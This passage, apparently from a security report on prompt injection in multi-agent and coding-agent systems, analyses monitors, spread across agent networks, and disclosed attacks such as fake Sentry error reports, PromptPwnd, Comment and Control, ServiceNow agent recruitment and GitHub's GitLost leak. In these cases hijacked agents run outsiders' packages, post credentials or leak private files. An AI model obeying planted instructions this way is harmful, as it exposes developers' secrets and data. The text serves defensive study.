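Safin and colleagues also found a case where filtering between agents helped. When the researcher agent read a document containing a fake approval, the validator never approved an unsafe task, but it became so strict that it blocked 49% of legitimate ones. A filter between the two agents removed claims of prior approval and reduced that share to 7%. With the filter, the validator approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, but the policy then stopped all of them. The fake approvals were conspicuous and the filter's instructions specified what to look for, so this is evidence only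 for a narrow filter.

### Monitoring the pattern of messages

A monitor can follow how messages move through the whole system instead of judging each one separately. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each run as a graph, with agents and tools as points and messages and tool calls as arrows. Before the system starts, a language model proposes the paths that normal tasks and likely attacks would take, and security experts correct the list.

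During a run, the monitor adds each new message or call to the graph. Other models check whether an agent is acting outside its role and whether a message contains an injection. The monitor also compares the path so far with the list of attack paths. If a path looks suspicious but no single step does, the monitor repeats the checks with stricter thresholds. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

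He and colleagues tested a monitor on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. It detected the prepared attacks, but these were case studies without detection or false-alarm rates. In the email assistant, the attacks followed the same paths as ordinary emails, so the monitor also had to check the content. It used language models for this, and an attacker may be able to fool those too.

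The same would be true at the example firm, where a hostile support message goes from the form to the triage agent and then to the repair agent, just like any other complaint. Monitoring could still reveal a loop that keeps producing tickets, or an agent that contacts a service it has never used before.

The monitor in Paul and Nandy's experiment did best against attacks on the orchestrator, reducing their success rate from 28% to 4.5%. This is probably because those attacks send work to the wrong agent or keep a task running, which changes the pattern of messages. The monitor could only read messages and ran in parallel with the agents, so another component has to halt the task before harm is done.

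*CASPIAN* (2026), which describes a later system that watches several channels between agents, found almost no difference between successful and unsuccessful attacks before the injection. The warning signs appeared in how the agents responded to it. Such a monitor may limit how far an attack spreads, but it can't reliably protect the first agent.

### From a laboratory chain to an event bus

Most of these experiments pass an attack along a chain or through a planned workflow. On a bus, many agents may receive it at once, which changes the odds considerably. Suppose each agent that receives a hostile message has a 31% chance of acting on it, and the chances are independent. The attack then gets through a chain of five agents with probability

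$$0.31^5 \approx 0.3\%,$$

but if five subscribers receive it directly, the chance that at least one acts on it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 \approx 84\%.$$

A long chain can make a bus look safer than it is. In practice, the agents' chances of passing on an attack aren't independent, especially when the agents run on the same model, as all the assistants did in a *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulation. A firm with a mixture of models might see less spread, but one weak agent with wide permissions would be enough to cause serious harm.

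The success of an attack also depends on the hijacked agent's position in the network. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) compared networks of six agents, one of them controlled by the attacker. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when that agent was at the hub of a star, 33% when all the agents were connected to one another, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. The triage agent is closer to a hub, because both other agents take its tickets. Researchers would therefore learn little about the danger from the triage agent by hijacking the reporting agent in a laboratory test.

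Experiments are better at showing that an attack route exists than at predicting how often attackers will use it. Some start with an agent that the researchers have already compromised, so they don't test how hard that first compromise would be. Production systems also contain far more ordinary traffic, and agents may never retrieve the hostile text. On the other hand, a real attacker can keep trying for months, and a firm's agents may exchange messages with other companies' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a firm can't see or control how an attack spreads through another organisation's agents before it reaches its own.

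The firm could measure part of this itself with a version of AIOpsShield's marker test. It would send harmless, distinctive statements through the support form, then search for them in tickets, notes, code changes and emails. That would show how far an outsider's text gets and where its label disappears, but not whether an agent would obey it. To find that out, the firm would have to test hostile text on a copy of the system whose tools can't affect anything real.

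## Attacks demonstrated on deployed systems

Security researchers have tried such attacks on products that companies use every day, and several of the routes described so far worked. Many of these researchers work for firms that sell protection against them, and they publish the attempts that succeeded. Their findings are therefore better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how often they happen.

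### A fake error report

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, showed that a single fake error report could lead a coding agent to run an outsider's code on a developer's computer. The report went in through the error tracker Sentry, which receives reports from code running in website visitors' browsers. That code has to contain the key that assigns each report to a project, so anyone who visits the website can read the key. Sentry explains in *Data Source Name (DSN)* that these keys are safe to publish because they let people submit events but not read any. It acknowledges that anyone can send a project whatever information they want, but calls such abuse rare.

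Sentry also runs an MCP server, which coding agents use to look up errors. When a developer asks an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent requests them from this server, which returns each report as formatted text. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a fake report formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on resolving an error. Sentry had received the text from an unknown sender with a public key, but the agent received it as the output of a trusted tool, in a format that gave it no way to distinguish the sender's text from Sentry's.

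The agents could run any command that the developer could. The fake advice led them to download and run a package that Tenet had published for the test. A hostile package could have stolen cloud and GitHub credentials and the addresses of private repositories. The danger came from giving one agent both a tool that reads strangers' text and a tool that acts on the developer's machine, since Sentry's server doesn't run commands.

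Tenet also told the agents to distrust what their tools returned, but they still ran the package. Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent sees the fix as the logical result of its own investigation, so it never applies a warning about outside data. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in server logs worked in much the same way, but on demonstration applications. Tenet's package ran at more than 100 real organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*.

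### What the figures count

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet found at least 2,388 exposed organisations and had an 85% success rate in controlled tests. The first figure is a count of organisations that could be attacked, while the second is how often attacks worked under test conditions.

A stranger can submit a report using the Sentry key of any of the 2,388 organisations. Sentry publishes these keys on purpose, so the number is a poor measure of risk. An organisation is in danger only if it also connects a coding agent to Sentry and lets that agent run commands, and nobody has published a count of organisations that do both.

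The 85% is harder to interpret because accounts of it differ. The Hacker News describes tests against more than 100 organisations, which would make that figure the number of attempts, but Tenet Security writes that more than 100 agents acted on the fake errors, which would make it the number of successes. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) gives the 85% for Claude Code alone, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it for the most popular agents together, including Cursor and Codex.

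With 85 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate would probably lie between 77% and 91%. That margin of error matters less than whether fake reports that no agent opened were counted as failures or excluded. If they were excluded, 85% is the chance that an agent obeys a fake report once it reads it, and the chance that a given fake report does harm is lower, perhaps much lower.

The rate also looks high compared with the few per cent that attackers achieve against current models on injection benchmarks, but those benchmarks seldom include false evidence that fits an agent's task. Press coverage names the coding tools but not the models they used, so older models could also account for some of the difference.

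### Sentry's reply

Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry agreed the problem existed but wouldn't change the underlying design because it considered the issue "technically not defensible". According to Hyrax's *Agentjacking* (2026), Sentry added that model vendors use middleware, software that sits between a model and its tools, to counter such attacks. Sentry also turned on a service-wide filter that blocks one string, which Hackread identifies as text from Tenet's own test.

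Sentry's position is reasonable. It can't distinguish fake crash reports from real ones, because both come from machines it doesn't control. A secret password wouldn't help, since the website would have to send it to every visitor's browser. Sentry also can't see what a customer's agent does with a report that has left its servers. It describes its MCP server as designed mainly for "human-in-the-loop coding agents", which suggests it expected a person to be watching.

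TechSpective reports that Sternberg doesn't dispute the reply but doesn't think it absolves anyone of responsibility. He compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to agree on who was responsible for which part of security, and no such agreement exists yet for agents.

The reply is convincing on whether Sentry can recognise a hostile report, but less so on whether Sentry's server has to present a stranger's text in a form that looks like Sentry's advice. Sentry should know which fields an outside sender can fill in and which words its own software adds. The server could return the two separately, label the sender's text as coming from an outsider, and neutralise the formatting characters so that a report can't imitate a heading.

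The notes in Sentry's *Security* predate the disclosure and include a section on prompt injection. The first measure in that section is to validate tool inputs, but the fake report arrived in a tool's output.

Labels alone probably wouldn't have stopped the agents, since Zhan and colleagues found that stating a source in words had little effect on what models did. But a customer's software could have used the labels to enforce a rule, such as asking the developer before running any command that appears in text from outsiders. Without labels, each customer has to work out which parts of Sentry's output a stranger could have written.

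The one-string filter will stop little beyond exact copies of Tenet's test. It shows that Sentry can inspect events as they arrive, so the hard part of building a better filter is knowing what to look for.

### What each layer would have seen

The positions compared earlier would have had very different views of this attack.

| Position | What it would have seen |
|---|---|
| Sentry's intake | A well-formed error report with a valid public key |
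| Sentry's MCP server | Which fields an outsider could write |
| The customer's gateway or event bus | At most a notice of a new error |
| Software around the agent | A tool result that mixes a stranger's text with Sentry's |
| Action check | A command to download and run an unfamiliar package |

The gateway and the bus do badly because the agent looks up the full report itself. Developers use MCP to connect agents directly to outside services, which makes such lookups common.

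Software around the agent would have had access to everything, but the detectors in the log experiment almost always missed false diagnoses of this kind. Replacing the error message with a placeholder would have stopped the attack, but it would also have hidden the text that a developer most needs when an error is real.

The attack was easiest to detect at the action check. A list of approved packages, a restricted network or a request for approval would have interrupted it, and keeping credentials off the machine would have reduced the harm. Tenet argues that security tools can't catch the attack because every step is authorised. That is true of tools that check only whether the developer may run the program.

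CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that sandboxed agents also followed the malicious instructions. This is weaker evidence against sandboxing than it sounds, because the harm depends mainly on whether the sandboxes contained anything worth stealing.

Checking packages against a strict list will also block some legitimate fixes. Fixing software often involves installing a new package, and Sternberg points out that telling a legitimate installation from a malicious one takes knowledge of the business.

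Tenet released free configurations for Claude Code and Cursor, which Callahan says require a person's approval before an agent runs commands that came from external tools. Tenet also concludes that the only place left to stop the attack is the moment when the agent decides to act, which is where it sells its product. The evidence supports putting a check at that point, but "only" is too strong because the MCP server could have kept the label.

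### PromptPwnd

The Sentry attack needed a developer to ask for help, but on a code host a stranger can start the agent directly. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. Many projects use it to have an agent sort new issues or review proposed changes. In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 disclosure for the security firm Aikido, Daelman showed how such an agent can leak the credentials it holds.

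The main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Anyone could open an issue there, and a workflow copied the issue's title and body into the prompt of an agent that sorted issues. GitHub recorded which account had opened the issue, but the prompt template, rather than an intermediate service, dropped that information and placed the stranger's words in the middle of the operator's instructions.

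As its one precaution, the template passed the title and body through environment variables, named values that a program reads separately from its commands. This prevents the command line from executing anything in the text, but it doesn't prevent a model that reads the same text from following instructions in it. The workflow therefore repeated the mistake of PHP's magic quotes.

The agent held three credentials: a key for the Gemini model, a Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Its few tools let it print text and view, edit and comment on issues. Daelman tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The agent wrote two of them into the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

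A short list of harmless-looking tools was therefore not enough protection. An action check based only on the type of action would have allowed the edit, because editing issues was the agent's job. The check could have used ordinary code to search the new text for exact copies of the agent's credentials, but a hijacked agent could disguise a credential first. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have been safer. Sorting issues doesn't require a cloud token, and software around the agent could have held the GitHub token and made the edits for it.

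Daelman reports that the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but does not name them. Aikido sells a scanner that finds such workflows, though it also published free detection rules. Some workflows with the pattern start only for people who can already change the repository, so strangers cannot trigger them.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub Actions have that restriction by default, but a project can switch it off. Daelman found that with it off in Anthropic's agent, it was almost always possible to leak a privileged token. Even when the workflow kept the issue out of the prompt, the agent looked up the text with its own tools, so cleaning the template would not have helped.

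### Comment and Control

Four months later, Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published a related attack with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Google had fixed its own repository's workflow in December, but that evidently didn't fix the general design, because its agent was successfully attacked again in April.

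The attacks all entered through text that outsiders can write, such as a pull request title, an issue body or a comment. SecurityV0 (2026) adds hidden HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but which remain in the text an agent reads. As in PromptPwnd, the outsider's text entered the agent's context alongside the workflow's secrets and tools. Stripping hidden comments would still leave a hostile title in place.

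The name "Comment and Control" is a play on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked machines. Here that channel was GitHub. The attacker's instructions arrived as repository text, and the stolen credentials could return the same way. In the test described in *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, the Claude agent posted its own API key as a comment. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) lists the repository's API keys and access tokens among the things at risk.

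A network restriction that blocks unknown servers would have helped in the Sentry case, but it is less effective here because these agents have to contact GitHub to do their work. The action check would have to inspect what they post there, or the agents would have to run without access to secrets. By default, GitHub Actions withholds a project's secrets when it runs workflows for pull requests from forks, so the danger depends partly on how each project starts its agent.

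The three vendors handled the reports as product bugs, and SecurityV0 notes that none received a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many companies find out what to repair by checking their software against that catalogue, so a customer that relied on it alone would have received no warning about any of the three agents. One argument for the vendors' approach is that the weakness lies partly in how customers set up their workflows.

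### A support ticket in an issue tracker

In August 2025, Zenity, which sells agent security, demonstrated an attack that passed from Zendesk through Jira to Cursor, a coding agent. Many organisations automatically copy support tickets from Zendesk, where customers write them, into Jira, where developers plan their work. Zenity sent a malicious support message by that route. When a developer asked Cursor to work on the resulting Jira ticket, the agent searched the project for credentials and sent them out.

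The label disappeared when ordinary integration software copied the ticket from Zendesk to Jira. Zendesk records a ticket as coming from a customer, but in Jira the copy sits among tickets that colleagues wrote. Almost the same thing happens to the stranger's message at the example firm, but this attack didn't require a model to paraphrase anything or anyone to fool a triage agent.

The integration was also the easiest place to preserve the label. It copies the text unchanged, and every item it handles originates with a customer, so it could label each one without any analysis. A filter at the company's gateway might have missed the message, because the message can travel from one outside service to the other without entering the company's network.

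Cursor responded that MCP servers connected to untrusted data are a known risk, and that users should use only servers with trusted content. The advice is sound but difficult to follow. A developer would reasonably have considered Jira trusted, but that changed when somebody, perhaps in another department, turned on the copying.

### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software for handling internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can discover one another and share work. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni showed that a user with few permissions could put instructions in a record and wait for a colleague with more permissions to have an agent process it. Even if that agent could do very little itself, it could enlist a more powerful agent, which then read or changed records with the colleague's permissions.

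This was possible because ServiceNow by default grouped agents into the same team and made newly published agents discoverable to the others. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection turned on. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings.

At the example firm, an engineer can put a check on the connection from the triage agent to the repair agent. Filtering particular connections is harder when agents choose their own helpers at run time, because any agent on the team may receive work from any other. An administrator can restore a known set of connections by dividing the agents into small teams. Requiring a person to supervise the powerful agents also helps.

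Permissions were also part of the problem, because the agents acted with the authority of the colleague who started the run, although the instructions came from someone with less authority. Under the rule David C relays, the agents' privileges would have dropped to those of the record's author as soon as they read it, and the recruited agent could have done only what the attacker was already allowed to do.

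### From demonstrations to losses

All these attackers were researchers. Whether criminals have used the Sentry attack was unclear when CPO Magazine covered it in June 2026.

The code-host route has probably already led to damage. In February 2026, security researcher Adnan Khan described how an issue's title could steer the AI agent that sorted issues for Cline, an open-source coding agent. An attacker could then tamper with a cache that the sorting workflow shared with the release workflow, and so reach the publishing credentials. Cline removed the sorting agent, but one publishing token stayed valid. About a week later, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which roughly 4,000 people downloaded before Cline withdrew it.

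The unauthorised version installed another legitimate AI agent, OpenClaw, so the harm was small compared with what the same access allowed. The token and the timing make Khan's route the likely explanation.

The route also relied on a privilege that no permission list would have revealed. The sorting agent had no authority to publish, so an action check on its publishing tools would have blocked nothing. But it could write to a cache, and a more powerful workflow trusted the cache's contents. A graph of the system would have shown the cache as a data store with an arrow from each workflow, like the shared files that architecture diagrams tend to leave out.

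### Planted instructions on the public web

The best evidence of how common planted instructions are comes from web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches in groups and by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

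The count is a minimum, because the search missed unfamiliar wording and most languages other than English. It also included many instructions that are not attacks. About 81% came from website operators, who often wanted to keep AI crawlers from reusing their content or to expose automated visitors. Only 220 came from user contributions such as comments and forum posts, which are the closest equivalent to a stranger's support message.

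Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted the whole collection by purpose. Instructions to produce nonsense were by far the largest group. Only 13 of the 15,387 cases were attempts to obtain secrets or an agent's hidden instructions, while 157 were attempts to make an agent run a command. Serious attempts seem to be rare, but they tended to target customer-support agents, which often have access to customer data and internal systems.

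The search also provides a rare measure of how a phrase filter performs on ordinary text. Only 43% of the 27,860 matches in the web copy were real injections. The rest were harmless, and the recurring types included tutorials and documentation. A filter that blocked every match would have removed more harmless text than injections, and it might do worse on an error tracker or code host whose users discuss software security.

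The researchers tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. Models followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of runs when given plain text and 1.1% when given a snapshot that preserved the page's structure. Small models reading plain text followed them most often, in 8% of runs.

Most of the instructions were in parts of the page that human visitors never see, and converting the page to plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. Cleaning can therefore make an injection more effective. A sanitisation layer that reduces messages to plain text, as many do, should first delete hidden text or record where each piece came from. The same applies to a triage agent that turns a formatted email into a paragraph.

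In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The task was only to write a summary, so these rates don't measure how often an agent with tools would have done something harmful.

The number of malicious cases seems to be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections on the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but two points are too few to establish a trend, and the level was still very low after the increase.

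### Private event streams

None of this measures how many planted instructions are in companies' support tickets and error reports, because a copy of the public web contains neither. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that such a copy underrepresents anything behind a login. Someone who wants a company's credentials has little reason to put an instruction on a public page, and a support form is of no use to a website operator who wants to confuse crawlers.

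The published disclosures can't fill the gap, because researchers choose targets where they expect to succeed and don't publish lists of agents that ignored a fake report. The small number of confirmed losses is also weak reassurance. In the Sentry attack, an agent ran a permitted command with a developer's permissions, and a victim who later found the stolen credentials in use might never connect them with an error report from the week before.

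The example firm could run the same kind of phrase search over a year of its own stored events and have someone read the matches. This would show whether anyone had tried the cruder attacks, but it would miss anything like Tenet's fake report, which looked like routine advice.

To find those, the firm would have to start from what its agents did. An engineer could list every package the agents installed, every new address they contacted and every credential they read, then trace each action back to the text that prompted it. An action supported only by a stranger's message deserves a closer look. The search is feasible only if the firm has kept records of where its tickets came from.

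## How GitHub guards agents that run on repository events

Unlike most firms, GitHub has a record of which account wrote each issue and comment, and how that account relates to the project. Its Agentic Workflows product, which runs AI agents when something happens in a repository, uses these records to decide what an agent may read. A maintainer describes the task in plain English, and a compiler turns it into a GitHub Actions workflow. The product entered technical preview in February 2026 and became generally available on 28 October, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

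GitHub's *Security Architecture* and *Under the hood* explain the defences around these agents in unusual detail. They describe what GitHub intends each layer to do, but neither gives an attack success rate or a false alarm rate, so they don't show how much protection the layers provide.

### From a new issue to the agent's prompt

Suppose a stranger reports a broken export button in an issue on a public repository and adds a paragraph addressed to any agent that reads it.

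The first check limits who can start a run. By default, only accounts with write permission or higher can, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, so the stranger's new issue doesn't start one. The stranger's text can still reach the agent in other ways. A project that wants new issues sorted automatically has probably let anyone start a run. A maintainer may assign the issue to a colleague, which can start a run on the maintainer's authority, or an agent that runs on a schedule may find the issue later. The check doesn't help in those last two cases because it doesn't cover who wrote the text.

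Next, software cleans the event's text. It disables mentions of other users and phrases that GitHub would treat as links to other issues. It removes control characters, replaces look-alike letters, and cuts anything beyond half a megabyte or 65,000 lines. It also redacts web addresses outside an approved list, because an address can carry stolen data out. It converts HTML tags to text in round brackets, so a comment that GitHub hides from human readers reaches the agent as visible text.

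The cleaning leaves a paragraph of plain English unchanged, so GitHub's diagram overstates its effect by labeling the result safe for AI consumption. The summary table in the same document is more accurate, listing only the prevention of unwanted mentions and bot triggers.

### Five levels of trust

Integrity filtering is the layer that could stop the stranger's paragraph. When the agent requests issues, comments or code, a gateway between the agent and GitHub removes every item below the integrity level the project has chosen. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, lists five levels.

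| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Anything by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous accounts and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from accounts that the project has blocked |

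For public repositories, GitHub automatically sets the minimum to "approved". If the stranger has no history on GitHub, the issue is at level "none", so an agent that requests the open issues receives neither the complaint nor the planted paragraph.

GitHub describes the filter as acting on the agent's tool calls. Text that a workflow copies directly from the event into the prompt goes through the cleaning stage instead. A project that lets strangers start runs therefore shouldn't assume that the minimum level applies to the text that started them.

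### How a maintainer raises a level

A maintainer can endorse an item by merging it, adding a label the project has chosen for this, or reacting with a particular emoji, such as a thumbs-up. A project can also list users and bots whose content always counts as approved. A maintainer's thumbs-down lowers an item's trust level and overrides any endorsement.

Let $a$ be the level that an item gets from its author or from being merged, $e$ the highest level that any endorsement or trusted list gives it, and $c$ the cap that a disapproval sets. If nobody has disapproved, $c$ is the top level. The item's level is then

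$$L = \min\{c,\ \max(a, e)\},$$

and the agent sees the item only if $L$ is at least the project's minimum. Content from blocked accounts is always hidden, whatever the formula gives.

If an engineer reads the stranger's issue and adds the label, $e$ becomes "approved" and the agent can read the whole issue. GitHub lets the issue's author edit it later, and the label stays on the issue when its text changes. A project should check whether an edit cancels the endorsement before relying on it. Emoji are riskier because maintainers already use a thumbs-up to show they like an idea, so someone who agrees with a comment could easily approve it for agents by accident.

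Two of the rules can also raise the trust level of a stranger's text without anyone reading it. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so a firm that automatically copies support tickets into one gives its customers' words the same level as its engineers'. The built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant. If Copilot summarises a stranger's issue in a comment, the rule would treat that comment as approved because Copilot wrote it, which is also how the triage agent's ticket gained trust.

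GitHub Next acknowledges another weakness. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything posted from it counts as approved.

The design separates labeling data from enforcing the agent's limits. A component called a guard interprets GitHub concepts, such as collaborators and merged commits, and attaches the labels. A simpler component compares the labels with the agent's limits without interpreting them. To add Jira, for example, GitHub would have to write a new guard but could leave the second component unchanged. An event bus with many producers would need a guard for each one, written by somebody who knows which of that producer's fields outsiders can fill in.

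### Why GitHub filters by origin

GitHub Next calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game". Attackers learn to reword an instruction, split it across fields or surround it with harmless text, and maintainers must keep deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. By contrast, an attacker can't change an account's relationship to a project by rewording a comment. In the filter tests described earlier, adaptive attackers beat most of the detectors, which supports this reasoning.

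The default level is a problem for projects that want to hear from outsiders, because an agent that sorts issues would receive none of the ones they write. On a popular project, those may be most of the issues. For this job, GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level, which admits regular contributors and excludes new accounts with no history. But the first report of a serious fault may well come from someone who has never posted before.

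A project that wants those reports can lower the minimum to "none", which excludes only blocked accounts. Otherwise, a person has to read and endorse each new issue, which is already much of the work of sorting them.

GitHub Next suggests the "merged" level for agents that review or refactor code. This level suits refactoring better than review, because a reviewer's main job is to read unmerged changes.

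The system logs everything it removes and counts the removals by user and by tool. A maintainer can start with a strict level, look at what the agent missed, and then relax the level. This is an advantage over a filter that silently drops text, but only if somebody reads the log.

### The agent, the firewall and the buffer

If the stranger's paragraph reaches the agent, the remaining layers limit what the agent can do. The agent runs in its own container with read-only permissions. A gateway outside the container holds the credentials for GitHub and other tools, and a proxy holds the key for the AI model. GitHub wanted agents to have no access to secrets, which should prevent leaks like those in Comment and Control, where agents could reach a workflow's credentials.

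This isolation is limited in practice because a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's files. GitHub therefore lets the agent see the host machine's file system but covers selected parts with empty folders. If GitHub or a project overlooked a folder containing a password, the agent could presumably read it.

A firewall limits the agent's web traffic to approved domains, so a hijacked agent can't upload data directly to an attacker's server. The agent must still be able to reach GitHub, where it could leak data by commenting on a public issue. *Under the hood* mentions this risk, which the next layer is meant to reduce.

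That layer, which GitHub calls safe outputs, is a buffer for proposed writes. The agent can propose a comment, an issue or a pull request, but the buffer holds the proposal until the agent has stopped. Ordinary code then checks whether the workflow permits that kind of write and whether the agent has stayed within its limit, such as three pull requests per run. The code also removes credentials and unwanted web addresses. *Kairos* proposes a similar staging area.

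A second AI agent then checks the proposed writes, any code changes and the original prompt for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. It can't write anything and returns only a pass or a fail. A fail stops every write from that run. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, which may be a weakness because Yang found that two model judges often missed the same harmful actions. Projects can add conventional security scanners, which would probably miss different harmful actions.

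If the writes pass, a separate job with narrow permissions carries them out. A job that posts a comment, for example, gets permission to write to issues but not to change code. Rojas reports that a project can also require a person to approve the job first. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs.

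### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security firm Noma disclosed a leak through this system. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and replied with a comment. The workflow's agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue on a public repository. It looked like a routine request from a sales executive and included a question about a file in a private repository. After the issue was assigned, the agent fetched the private file and posted its contents in a public comment. The file contained only a line or two of test text, but the same method could have exposed anything the agent could read.

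The attack crossed two boundaries. The stranger's question became part of the agent's task, and private data then passed into a public comment. No step required the agent to exceed its permissions.

Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this, and that the researchers got past them by trying variations until adding one word changed the outcome. Levi doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the attack's success rate can't be calculated from the test. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is now well behind Anthropic's newest models. A current model might refuse more often, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test.

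### Which layers were on

mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces part of the test's configuration and reports that GitHub's standard defences were running.

| Layer | State in the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check on who starts a run | An assignment started the run | Didn't stop it |
| Cleaning of event text | A standard stage | Leaves plain English intact |
| Integrity filtering | Present, minimum level not shown | The issue reached the agent |
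| Read-only permissions | On | Prevented changes, allowed reading |
| Firewall | On | The data left through GitHub itself |
| Limit on writes | One comment allowed | Worked, but the comment held the private file |
| AI threat check | On | Let the comment through |

At the default level for public repositories, the integrity filter should have hidden a stranger's issue from the agent's tools. It is unclear why the text still reached the agent. The configuration takes the minimum level from a variable whose value mcp.directory doesn't give, so the researchers may have used a lower level. The default may also have been introduced later, or the text may have reached the agent through the event instead of a tool call.

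Alternatively, the issue may have come from an account the project trusted. The test would then show what the agent does with a misleading request it reads, but not that a stranger's request would get through at the default level. This matters because Levi presents the attack as open to anyone without credentials.

It is also unclear which guardrail the added word bypassed. mcp.directory attributes the failure to the AI threat check. Levi writes that the word made the model reframe its output instead of refusing, which sounds more like a failure of the first agent's own model. Either way, if the threat check was on, it failed, because the comment appeared. Removing credentials could not have helped, because the file contained none.

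### The missing rule about secrecy

The configuration limited which repositories the agent could read and which kinds of write it could propose, but it accepted any content in the comment. As mcp.directory points out, nothing compared the comment's text with the place it came from.

GitHub's own label system includes a rule that would have made this comparison. Data from a private repository carries a secrecy tag, and an agent may read the data only if its own label already includes that tag. If $S$ stands for a set of secrecy tags, the agent may write to a destination only when

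$$S(\text{agent}) \subseteq S(\text{destination}).$$

An agent allowed to read the private file therefore has that repository's tag. A public comment has no tags, so the rule forbids the agent to post one, even if the issue asks for one. But GitHub Next states that the system so far only records these tags and doesn't enforce the rule. It concludes that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories.

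That admission is hard to reconcile with the product's website, where GitHub advertises six layers that "prevent agents from leaking private data". The layers make many leaks harder, especially leaks of credentials, but GitLost shows that they don't prevent every leak.

### Whose fault it was

Several developers objected to the disclosure in comments on the researchers' own test issue. The workflow's declared permissions covered only the public repository. To reach the private one, the researchers had to create a token with wider access and give it to the agent. GitHub confirms that reading other repositories requires such a token, and its documentation already advised projects to grant access to as few repositories as possible.

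mcp.directory replies that a demonstration always has to set up the condition it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar set-up. Nobody has published a figure, and Rojas notes that GitHub hasn't even released adoption numbers. One token for the whole organisation is much easier to manage than a separate token for each repository, so the mistake is probably not rare. The objection is right that careful configuration would have prevented the leak. It is less convincing as a defence of the product, which supports work across repositories and has labels that could have caught the error.

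Levi told SC Media, in *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, that the danger comes from a mismatch between an agent's permissions and its inputs. In GitLost, the agent could access private repositories while taking input from a public one.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub seems to have made no public statement about GitLost. According to mcp.directory, Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, and GitHub did not answer The Register's request for comment. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* and the news site Forkast report that GitHub updated its documentation, so The Next Web's article probably came before the change. Forkast adds that the new text describes the vulnerable configuration, and that GitHub issued neither a security advisory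 nor a CVE.

A warning in the documentation helps teams that read it before building a workflow, but teams that already had the vulnerable setup could easily miss it.

The October release added stronger isolation. Rojas reports that agents can now run inside small virtual machines, with enclaves designed to stop leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Noma demonstrated this kind of leak, though Rojas doesn't connect the enclaves to Noma's demonstration. The enclaves seem to have no published tests, so it is too early to say whether they would have stopped GitLost.

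### Guidance from Amazon, OWASP and the NCSC

Amazon's Agentic AI Lens, a design guide for companies that build agents, calls for a check on every input surface. GitHub's design is incomplete by that standard, because integrity filtering covers content on GitHub but not the web pages an agent may read through the firewall or the results it may get from another company's tools. GitHub Next plans to extend the labels to other sources, each of which will need its own guard.

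Checking every input for suspicious wording would not have stopped GitLost, because the issue read like an ordinary office request. Amazon's advice is more useful for finding inputs that have no check at all, such as event text that goes directly into a prompt.

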